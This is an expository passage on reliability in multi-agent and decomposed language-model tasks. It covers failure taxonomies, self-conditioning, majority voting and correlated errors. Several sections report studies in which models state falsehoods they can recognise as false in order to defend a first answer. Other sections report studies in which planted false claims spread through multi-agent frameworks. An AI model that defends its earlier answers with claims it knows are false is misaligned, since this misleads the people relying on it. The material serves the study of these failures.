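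Training also helped, but mostly on questions of the sizes used in training. Training a second model on questions with two, four and six facts cut its failure rate from 70% to 9% at four facts, but only from 81% to 72% at eight. This favours trees with low breadth, where each merge combines only a few subanswers.

The compositionality gap probably overstates how often merges fail in a decomposition tree. A model that answers a two-step question in a single pass has to split it, find both facts and combine them, and it could fail at any of these steps. In a tree, the merge is given the subanswers. The gap does show that developers can learn little about the root by testing the leaves one by one. A developer who tested only the leaves would rate the three models in *Composition Collapse* as nearly equal.

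### What failure records can tell

Working systems fail in more ways than laboratory questions suggest. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven popular frameworks in which several language-model agents share a task. Human experts read records of the agents' work and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups. In the latest version, based on 1,642 records, the shares are:

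| Group | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 44% |
| Coordination between agents | 32% |
| Checking the result | 24% |

An earlier version, based on just over 200 records, gave shares of 42%, 37% and 21%, which *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes.

Specification failures correspond only loosely to wrong splits, and coordination failures to wrong merges. Specification includes ambiguous prompts and badly defined roles, which can ruin a task even if nobody splits it wrongly. Coordination includes the messages between agents as well as the combining of their answers. No group covers agents that understood their part but got it wrong, so we can't tell from the shares how often leaves fail compared with splits. The shares do suggest that many failures come from how people set up the work and how agents exchange it, and more accurate leaf answers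 would not fix those.

The shares also depend on which failures the categories can describe. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorts failures that developers reported on GitHub into 65 types, and 63% of the reports fall under types with no counterpart among the older scheme's 14. The researchers examined 50 of the reports individually and judged that 39 didn't fit the older scheme.

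## Building on wrong intermediate answers

When a wrong travel figure makes flat A look cheaper, the person who adds up the costs takes the figure as given, reasons correctly from it and reaches a wrong conclusion. The mistake was made at the leaf, so it doesn't count towards the merge's per-node error rate.

A different fault can look similar from outside. Suppose the person adding the figures can see a page of earlier sums, several of them wrong, and makes a slip they would have avoided on a clean page. This is a new error, so it does raise the per-node error rate. Correcting the figures being added would not fix it, whereas correcting the travel figure would have fixed the first conclusion.

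### Mistakes that breed new mistakes

Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task separates the two faults. A model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn names a word, and the model must look up its number and add it to a running total, so it needs no outside knowledge and no plan of its own. A turn counts as correct if the new total follows from the model's previous total, even if that one was wrong, so only new errors lower the score.

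All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them in this test, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on, although a constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would also have produced that result. Either the growing text or the growing number of mistakes in it could have caused the fall.

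The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. They suspect this happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

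Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but they still did worse as the share of errors increased. The accuracy of Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering stayed steady even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Asking models without this training to think step by step did not have the same effect.

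Reasoning also lets models take far more steps within a single turn. In 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432. Both have since had several successors, so these figures don't show what current models can do.

How quickly accuracy falls also depends on what each step requires. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested the same range of Qwen3 models on a counter that they only had to increase by one. The models stayed accurate where they had failed on the running sum. Sinha and colleagues had already found that models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers alone or adding pairs of numbers alone. Keeping a running total of numbers supplied directly was harder, and doing both the lookup and the running total was harder still.

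A decomposition tree gives some protection against self-conditioning because each node receives a few subanswers instead of a long record of earlier work. Similarly, Gemma3 12B maintained a running sum for longer when its context held only the most recent turns. Shortening the context suits this task unusually well because the next total depends only on the last one, but it doesn't correct an error in that last total.

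In realistic tasks, it is hard to tell self-conditioning from building on a wrong answer. Sinha and colleagues reviewed other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and judged that self-conditioning resembled what went wrong in about 48% of the failures in a simulated household, 33% in a simulated web shop and 20% on a set of general research questions. These rough estimates include agents that misjudged their progress because they relied on their own earlier outputs, which is closer to building on a wrong answer.

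### Defending a first wrong answer

A model can also produce false claims to support an answer it has already given. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, or whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models nearly always answered yes or no before explaining. GPT-4, for instance, answered that 9,677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745 (which is actually 9,685). In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

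When the researchers presented such false claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own as false and GPT-4 87%. On the senator and flight questions, the models' original mistake was to answer yes, so a general habit of answering no can't explain this. The models made false claims that they could recognise as false, apparently to stay consistent with their first word. The researchers call this *snowballing*.

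The overall accuracy, 40% for ChatGPT and 17% for GPT-4, understates the models' ability, because every question of a given kind had the same right answer and a model biased towards the wrong one got most of them wrong. Error rates fell sharply when the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking before the answer, to zero on senators and at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained claims that it could recognise as false. Reasoning first prevents a hasty commitment to yes or no, but a mistake within the reasoning can also lead to further false claims.

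Models that reason before answering are now common, so the original test no longer reflects typical use. But in long factual answers, false claims still tend to follow one another. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how much more likely an unsupported claim is after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio of the two probabilities rose with model size, from 1.08 to 1.71, in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

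The paper's figures don't support a general claim that bigger language models are less reliable, although it opens with that statement. The chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% in the smallest of these models to 29% in the largest. Multiplying these chances by the ratios gives the chance after an unsupported claim, which also fell, from about 80% to 50%. A first mistake makes more difference to the largest model because that model makes fewer mistakes otherwise.

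False claims might cluster only because some topics are harder than others. To test for a causal effect, Chakrabarti steered models away from words on which their disagreement with a stronger model was unusual, doing so only between one false claim and the start of the next. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims, depending on the model. The words just after a false claim therefore seem to help produce the next one, although the stronger model's knowledge may also have prevented some.

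A model can be influenced by wrong answers it didn't produce. *Pigeonholing* (2026) placed randomly chosen wrong answers to difficult multiple-choice science questions in the conversation. When the seven open models tested then answered incorrectly, more than 75% of their wrong choices repeated one of the planted answers. Each question had three wrong options, so a single planted answer would match about a third of wrong choices by chance. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer in the conversation, even a wrong one, so their confidence did not signal the errors.

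### False claims passed between agents

When several language-model agents share a task, a false claim can fade or spread. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three agents write and revise texts on ten familiar topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original request and everything written before. The score for unsupported content, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.42 after the first agent to 0.27 after the third. Of the claims tracked from one agent to the next, the later agent corrected 35%, weakened 19%, left 21% unchanged, made 7% worse and dropped 11%.

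Part of this improvement comes from the choice of models. In the main experiment, the average scores by model match the average scores by position exactly, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote first and Llama 3 70B always wrote last in the three-agent chains. In tests of other orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had a final score of about 0.33, compared with 0.42 when it wrote first, so more than half of the improvement remains when the model is the same. Revision also lowered factual accuracy from 0.79 to 0.77, probably because the later agents removed some true details along with the false ones.

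In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how false claims spread in six popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems. In each, they gave the first agent an outdated notice about a change of data source and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six, every agent eventually did, and having an agent review the work didn't reliably stop the spread.

The two results probably differ because of what the agents could check. A model asked to revise a text about photosynthesis knows a good deal about the subject, but it has no independent knowledge of where a particular team keeps its data. Most nodes in a decomposition tree are closer to the second case. For example, the person adding up the cost of a flat can't check the train fare from memory.

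A false claim also spreads more when it looks authoritative. The outdated notice was part of the first agent's instructions. When the researchers instead inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final output, except in one combination of framework and task, where it did so 47% of the time. When they made the claim look credible, it reached the final output in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth. A subanswer already has some credibility because it comes from the node assigned to produce it.

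In two frameworks where a central agent directs the others, a false claim that began with the central agent spread to the whole system, while one that began with a subordinate had infection rates of only 16% and 10%. Yu and colleagues likewise found that the errors they planted did most harm in the input that all agents shared. In a decomposition tree, a false assumption in the split at the root can reach every node below it, while an error in a leaf has to survive each merge on the way to the root.

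Xie and colleagues describe the spread with two quantities. In each round, an agent that reads a neighbour's false claim adopts it with probability β, and an agent that has adopted it drops it with probability δ. A claim held by few agents at first then tends to grow if

β × ρ > δ

where ρ, the spectral radius of the network, reflects how strongly messages feed back through its loops. If five agents all read one another, ρ is 4. The researchers' estimates for this kind of network were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, so the left side is 1.48 and the claim spreads quickly.

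A tree where answers only move upwards has no loops, so ρ is zero and a false claim can't gain strength by circulating, but it can still reach the root. The estimate of β for agents in a chain was 0.92. If each of the four merges above a leaf in the 121-node tree adopted a wrong subanswer at that rate, a false claim from the leaf would reach the root 0.92⁴ ≈ 72% of the time.

The paper also argues that errors become harder to correct with time. As evidence, it reports that the error affected 1.0 rounds when the correction came at step two and 3.9 when it came at step six. But this only counts the wrong material that had built up before the correction, which is bound to increase with delay. It doesn't show whether a late correction is less likely to work.

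Sending faulty work back for correction can limit some of this damage. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) introduced 15 kinds of fault into three multi-agent systems and measured the share of normally solved tasks that each system still solved. When the fault was an unworkable plan, a system that wrote software in a fixed sequence of stages still solved 44% of these tasks with DeepSeek-V3 and 56% with GPT-5. A system that answered questions about tables, in which one agent judged each answer and sent back faulty ones, still solved more than 89% with either model. But the two systems did different kinds of work, so the review loop may not explain the whole difference.

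GPT-5, the stronger model, was also better at detecting false statements. When the researchers inserted false statements into the software-writing system's messages, the system still solved 45% of its usual tasks with GPT-5, but only 23% with DeepSeek-V3.

### How people carry a best guess forward

When people use the uncertain answer to one question as evidence for the next, they also tend to pick the most likely answer and treat it as certain. Gettys, Kelly and Peterson (1973) reported this in *The Best Guess Hypothesis in Multistage Inference*.

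Suppose there is a 70% chance that a stain in flat B is damp and a 30% chance that it is an old spill. Major repairs are 80% likely if it is damp and 10% likely if it is a spill. Someone who decides that the stain is damp will put the chance of repairs at 80%. The correct figure is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59%.

The gap widens with another stage. The couple has a 90% chance of having to move out for a few weeks if there are repairs, and a 5% chance if there aren't. Someone who takes the repairs for granted will put the chance of moving out at 90%, but the correct figure is 0.59 × 0.9 + 0.41 × 0.05 = 55%. Their final confidence depends only on the last step because they discarded the earlier doubts.

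This shortcut saves effort because there is only one case to think through at each stage. In a decomposition tree, the person doing the merge may have no choice but to take it. A subanswer such as "the stain is damp" leaves out the 30% chance of a spill, and the person can't take that chance into account unless the tree passes up probabilities as well as answers.

People are also inclined to accept an answer because a machine produced it, a tendency called *automation bias*. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people monitor instruments during a simulated flight. Those with a highly reliable but not perfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than those without one. They missed events when the aid failed to alert them, and they followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right.

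These participants could have caught the aid's mistakes by checking the other instruments, but a person merging subanswers often has nothing comparable to check. Even people asked to judge a step may not be suspicious enough, as Ought's overly generous judges showed.

### The price of doubt

A node could avoid relying on wrong subanswers by redoing the work behind each one, but the question was split to avoid that work. If every node in the 121-node tree repeated all the work beneath it once, the tree would answer each leaf five times and do 547 nodes' worth of work instead of 121.

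Redoing work also creates new chances for error. Sinha and colleagues told models to check their running total before each turn and recalculate it if needed. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step improved at first but then collapsed sooner, because the checks used up their context. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the checks. A node that overrules its subanswers can't be more accurate than its own estimates. If subanswers are right 95% of the time and the node's quick estimate is right 70% of the time, always preferring the estimate lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points.

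Complete trust can do just as much harm. In one test, Jia and colleagues told the judging agent in the table system to accept another agent's work without checking it, then introduced errors into that work. With GPT-5, the system solved only 6% of the tasks it normally solved, compared with 71% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 mostly obeyed the instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and questioned the work. Because GPT-5 was doing what it was told, the result doesn't show that weaker models make better judges. But it is natural to tell a model in a decomposition tree to take subanswers as given, and a model that obeys will pass on any errors in them.

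The practical compromise is to doubt some inputs more than others. Xie and colleagues built a filter that compares each claim in a message with a record of confirmed claims and can check uncertain ones against outside evidence. They measured how often the agents produced a usable result without the planted error, and the average amount of text processed for each such result.

| Uncertain claims verified | Usable, error-free results | Tokens per such result |
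|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 21,227 |
| Only those from central agents | 91% | 30,844 |
| All | 93% | 57,610 |

Verifying every uncertain claim cost nearly twice as much as verifying only those from central agents, and raised the success rate by only two percentage points. The researchers got these figures by planting false claims, and the best place to check will differ from one system to another. A modest error in any figure in the couple's cost table could reverse the verdict, but the rent is printed in the lease, so their time is probably better spent rechecking the train fare.

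## Answering the same node several times

To recheck the train fare, both partners and a friend could look it up separately, and the couple could use the figure that at least two of them found. This is *redundancy*, which means answering the same node several times and choosing among the answers, here by majority vote.

If three answers to a node are each wrong 1% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. Taking a majority vote of three answers at every node raises the root accuracy of the 121-node tree from 30% to 96% and triples the work.

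| Answers per node | Node error, if each answer errs 1% | Root accuracy | Node error, if each answer errs 5% | Root accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 96% | 0.7% | 41% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 87% |

Taking the majority vote of three answers turns a small error rate into about three times its square, so voting reduces errors by the largest factor when the answers are already good. The figures in the table are calculated as if mistakes were independent, but copies of one model often make the same mistakes.

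The voters should also be about equally accurate. If one agent errs 1% of the time and two others err 20% of the time, their majority is wrong 4.3% of the time, so the first agent would do better alone. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies a statistical model to a trio of language-model agents. Under this model, the trio's failures on the harder part of the test come mainly from the two weaker agents failing together and outvoting the strongest, which rarely failed.

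### Where to hold the vote

The same 363 answers could instead fill three complete trees, with a single vote on their final answers. Each tree is right only 30% of the time, so at least two of them are right only 21% of the time. Even if no two wrong trees gave the same answer, the vote would need 15 trees, or 1,815 answers, to be right 96% of the time.

Suppose each of three trees contains one mistake that reaches its root, and the mistakes are at different nodes. Voting at every node would remove all three mistakes, because the other two copies of each affected node are right, but voting only at the root would fail because all three answers there are wrong.

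Engineers faced the same choice when they built computers with triple modular redundancy, which runs three copies of a module and takes the majority output. As Lyons explains, the module can be a complete computer or something as small as an adder or a single gate. In a decomposition tree, using small modules also requires the copies to work on the same subquestions, so the system has to settle on one split before it can compare subanswers.

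### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Voting circuits go back to John von Neumann's 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956. Von Neumann wanted to build reliable machines from parts that sometimes fail. The basic part was a majority gate, which takes three yes-or-no inputs and outputs the value that at least two of them share. With probability ε, the gate malfunctions and outputs the opposite value.

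If the three inputs should agree and each is wrong with probability η, the output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The last bracket is the chance of a wrong majority. If ε is below 1/6, the error rate settles below 50% after many layers of gates. For ε = 8%, it settles at about 11%. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error rate approaches 50%, and the output carries no information about the input. Majority merges have a stricter limit of 1/9 if a failed merge always gives a wrong answer. The limit for gates is higher because a gate that malfunctions after receiving a wrong majority outputs the right value by accident.

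The inputs to a computing gate usually needn't agree, so a single wrong input can spoil the output. Von Neumann therefore alternated computing layers with voting layers and proved that this design keeps errors under control if ε is below 0.73%. Each added level of depth roughly triples the number of gates, which von Neumann considered impractical.

An alternative, multiplexing, replaces each wire with a large bundle of wires and reads the value that nearly all of them carry. Extra layers of majority gates keep nearly all the wires in agreement. If 20% of the wires are wrong, one layer of faultless gates reduces the share to about 10%, and a second to 3%.

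Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that 1/6 is the exact limit on the failure rate for formulas built from noisy three-input gates of any kind. A formula is a circuit in which each gate's output feeds only one other gate, so it has the shape of a tree. Their proof that reliable computation is possible below this limit requires every gate to fail at exactly the same known rate. If some gates may fail less often, the best guarantee they cite holds only up to about 8.4%.

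The maximum tolerable noise depends on the type of gate. Evans and Pippenger (1998) put it at about 8.9% for NAND, a common two-input gate. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, derived a formula for gates with any odd number of inputs, which gives 23% for five inputs and 27% for seven.

Language-model systems have an advantage over these circuits because an ordinary program can count the votes almost without error. The copies at a node can then all start from the same accepted subanswers, so answering each node three times only triples the work. If the counting were unreliable too, each copy would need separately computed inputs, and three copies at each of the example tree's five levels would require answering every leaf 3⁵ = 243 times.

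### From circuits to reasoners

In 2016 Christiano applied the idea to reasoners and called it *reliability amplification*. Each round of amplification raises the failure rate, because the assistants can fail too, so he wanted a second procedure to lower the rate again after each round.

In this procedure, three agents discuss a question and each proposes an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. Two bad agents in one group would be rare, so the important case is one bad agent with two good ones. The procedure helps in that case only if good agents recognise good proposals more often than chance.

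Voting is based on approval rather than on identical answers because a broad question can have many good answers. In Christiano's example, each agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. Two good agents will hardly ever pick the same answer, so voting can't reduce the failure rate below 1% unless they can agree on one of their proposals.

Long tasks are harder still because an agent's first action may make sense only as part of a plan that no other agent knows. Accepting that action then commits the group to following that agent. To keep voting on later actions, the agents need a shared plan that any of them could continue. A bad agent that is much cleverer than the others could also persuade them to make a subtly bad choice.

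Together, the two procedures reduce the failure rate only if it starts low enough. Suppose adding assistants multiplies the failure rate by ten, and voting then turns a rate *r* into about 3*r*². A starting rate of 1% rises to 10% and ends up at about 3%, while a starting rate of 0.1% rises to 1% and ends up at 0.03%. The break-even point is a starting rate of one in 300.

### A million moves without an error

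*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes MAKER, a system that votes at every step. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate dropped to zero.

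MAKER uses separate model calls for each move. Each call receives the position of every disk, the previous move and a fixed strategy. If the previous move didn't move the smallest disk, the model must move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it must make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. The model returns its move and the resulting position, which become part of the input for the next move.

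For each move, the system collects answers until one of them leads every other by *k* votes. Suppose an answer is right with probability *p*, where *p* is above 50%, and all wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

To see why, take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins. It contains exactly *k* more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins, and the original is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the swapped one. All winning sequences pair up this way, so the odds in favour of the right answer equal the same ratio.

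If *p* is 0.998, a lead of two votes leaves an error rate of about four in a million per move. Over the whole task, that means about four expected errors and a 1.5% chance of a perfect run. A lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about eight in a billion and raises the chance of a perfect run to 99%.

### Why small steps keep voting cheap

At this accuracy, raising the required lead *k* by one vote makes errors 499 times rarer, so a task can be about 500 times longer with the same chance of success. The required *k* therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*. Under the same assumptions, a lead of four votes would give a task of a billion steps a 98% chance of success. Reaching a lead of *k* takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes on average, or just over three per move in the example. The total number of votes grows roughly in proportion to *s* × ln *s*.

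*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves a related result for cases with many possible wrong answers. If the right answer is more likely than any other by at least γ at every step, then 2 × ln(*An*/δ)/γ² votes per step are enough to keep the chance that the whole task fails to at most δ, where *A* is the number of possible answers and *n* is the number of steps. The number of votes needed per step again grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, but halving γ quadruples it.

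The expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves each call makes before the vote. A reply with *m* moves is right only if all of them are, which has probability *p*^*m*, and most faulty replies differ from one another. In the MAKER analysis, the expected cost for a given *k* therefore grows in proportion to 1/*p*^(*m*−1). With *p* = 0.998, calls of 100 moves cost about a fifth more than single moves, calls of 1,000 about seven times as much, and calls of 10,000 about 500 million times as much. This assumes that accuracy per move stays the same in long replies, but it would probably fall.

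### Discarded replies and one stubborn move

The researchers chose a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, because it had the lowest expected cost among the commercial models they compared, although o3-mini made fewer errors. To check whether its errors were independent, they ran the small model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found none that it got wrong both times. They then ran the full puzzle, requiring a lead of three votes, and solved it without error.

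MAKER discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Short replies were wrong about once in 1,000 times, but beyond about 700 tokens the error rate rose to around 10%, as the model got confused early and then made no progress. Long replies were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average error rate. Discarding replies mainly helped by reducing the number of moves whose first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent and equally likely on every move, the whole run should have had at most one or two such moves. It had far more when the researchers kept long replies and repaired badly formatted ones.

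Most moves needed only three votes, but move 10,241 needed 18 rounds. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In the wrong replies that the researchers printed, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. It recorded the resulting position in two different ways, so the vote counted these mistakes as two separate answers. If the vote had compared only the moves, it would have combined them into one wrong answer with more votes.

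### What the million moves take for granted

MAKER's voting corrects mistakes in carrying out a plan, but the researchers supplied the plan. In a decomposition tree, voting on the subanswers can't repair a wrong split of the question, such as the one that left out the service charge.

The system also passed the complete position from one call to the next. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) shows that in a task of a million steps, the chance of losing something essential between steps must be about one in a million or less, however good the voting is. Subanswers in a decomposition tree are usually summaries, which can leave out something essential. If each of the 120 messages in the example tree has a 0.1% chance of doing so, root accuracy can't exceed 89%, even if every vote is right.

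It must also be possible to compare the answers exactly. Two calls that choose the same move and describe the resulting position correctly return identical lists of numbers, but two good accounts of a flat's faults will hardly ever match word for word.

Finally, voting works only if the right answer is the most frequent one at every step. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested this on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places along a line. With 16 pieces a side, voting raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 4% to 96%. With 15 a side, the model was wrong more than half the time on a few moves, and voting failed. Average accuracy per step therefore isn't enough to predict whether a long task will succeed.

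A short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi perfectly, which is an obvious objection to the MAKER result. The researchers reply that they were testing whether language models can carry out very long tasks, not trying to produce solutions, and that the puzzle lets them choose the length and check every move. That justifies the puzzle as a test of execution. But the puzzle is easy to program because its states are exact and each step has a single right move, and work that people can't simply program often lacks these features.

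### Votes on open-ended work

The MAKER researchers also ran a small trial on multiplication in which the plan wasn't fixed in advance. Model calls proposed ways to split a problem in two, other calls voted for the best proposal, and the system split the parts again where necessary. Calls also voted on the answers to the smallest problems and on how to combine them. With enough votes, the system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Voters chose from a list of candidates, as in Christiano's scheme, so two calls didn't have to propose the same split independently. Multiplication has exact answers and well-known ways to divide the work, so this is only modest evidence about open-ended questions.

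*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applies voting to business tasks such as checking invoices, routing customer complaints and analysing contracts. The system collects five answers to each subtask and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It groups answers with similar lists, so "$5M" and "5 million" can count as the same vote. If the largest group contains at least 60% of the answers, a language model picks the best answer in it. Otherwise, the system collects more answers, up to 13.

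The researchers, who work at the AI company Lyzr, report that this reduced errors from 5% of subtasks to 3.4 per million. That figure is hard to believe. They put the correlation between errors of different model families at about 0.08, and with that correlation their formula allows up to about 4,000 errors per million, however many copies vote. They also report that 11% of votes were close enough to need more answers. If five copies each erred independently 5% of the time, only about 2% of votes would be as close as three to two. Either the copies were less accurate or less independent than the calculation assumes, or the system often failed to group answers that meant the same thing. The system could also wrongly group different answers that look similar, such as two invoice totals that differ by one digit.

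## When the copies make the same mistake

Suppose both partners and a friend look up the train fare on the same website, which still lists last year's prices. All three find the same wrong figure, and taking a vote only makes the couple more confident in it. A fourth person who checks the same website won't help.

Errors are *correlated* if they occur together more often than independent errors would. A *systematic error* recurs each time someone asks the same question, so repetition doesn't remove it. Correlation can also be weaker. If a model gets hard questions wrong 30% of the time and easy ones 1% of the time, its errors are correlated because copies that share a hard question are all more likely to fail. Voting still removes some of these errors.

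### What correlated votes are worth

Count a vote as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If each vote is wrong with probability *q*, its variance is *q*(1 − *q*). Now take *n* votes in which every pair has correlation *r*. Their sum contains *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each covariance being *r* times a single variance. Averaging divides the total by *n*², so the variance of the average is

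*q*(1 − *q*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*

Independent votes would give *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*. The correlated votes therefore have the same variance as a smaller number of independent ones, the *effective number of votes*:

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/*r* and never exceeds it.

| Votes | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.19 |
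| 9 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 1.22 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.4, the first three votes provide two thirds of everything that voting can ever provide.

### An error that voting leaves in place

With independent errors, three votes per node raised the root accuracy of the 121-node tree from 30% to 96%. Suppose instead that half of the 1% error rate comes from nodes that the model always gets wrong. Three votes per node reduce the other half from 0.5% to less than 0.01%, but the systematic 0.5% remains. The node error rate is then about 0.51%, and root accuracy is only 54%. Five votes per node raise it to 54.5%, and further votes add almost nothing.

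The correlation between two answers to the same node is about 0.5 in this example, so three answers count as 1.5 independent votes, and no number of answers counts as more than two. However many votes the system takes, it can reach 90% accuracy at the root only if the model makes systematic errors on fewer than about one in 1,150 nodes.

A developer who knows the right answers can estimate what share of the errors is systematic by asking each question twice. If errors were independent, a 1% error rate would make both answers wrong on about one question in 10,000. In the example, both would be wrong on about 50.

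### Two correlations with opposite effects

Errors can be correlated between copies of one node or between different nodes of one tree. Take three answers that are each right 90% of the time, and compare independent errors with errors that always occur together:

| How the answers are used | Independent errors | Errors always together |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one question, majority vote | 97.2% right | 90% right |
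| Three different questions, all needed | 72.9% right | 90% right |

When copies tend to make the same mistakes, voting works less well because they can't correct each other. Correlation between errors at different nodes helps, because the same number of errors then falls on fewer trees.

Both effects can be present in one system. In the 54% example, the systematic errors were spread evenly over all trees. If they occurred only in the tenth of trees that cover a difficult topic, and affected 5% of the nodes in those trees, the average node would be as reliable as before. But root accuracy with three votes per node would be about 89%, because nearly all trees on that topic would fail and nearly all others would succeed. A developer therefore can't predict from a single figure for the correlation of errors whether a tree will be better or worse.

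### Programs written apart that failed together

Long before language models, software engineers hoped to make systems more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write a program from the same specification and the system takes the majority output. The calculated benefit depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They had instructions not to discuss the work, and each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't filter out the same faults everywhere.

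The researchers then ran every program on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on some inputs, eight programs failed at once. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 would be expected if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson had suspected that failures would coincide, because people tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, such as boundary conditions. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

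Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. Later replications also found common faults, though at varying rates. In 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 69 programs by coding agents from five vendors, as Shape of Code reports:

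| Programs | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

In two of the three languages, the agents' programs had about 70 times the predicted number of joint failures, compared with ten times for the students' programs. The agents' programs still had only about a third as many joint failures as the students' in each language. Their ratio was higher because the individual programs failed less often, which lowered the prediction, but joint failures didn't fall as much. The nearly identical counts suggest that the same inputs may have caused trouble in every language. All the programs also followed one specification, which could have caused the same mistake in several of them.

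In these experiments, programs could fail together while giving different wrong answers, because each produced 241 results per input and one wrong result counted as a failure. Copies do less harm when their wrong answers differ. Two wrong programs that disagree can't form a majority of three, so a system could at least notice that something is wrong.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

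In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they shared neither. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

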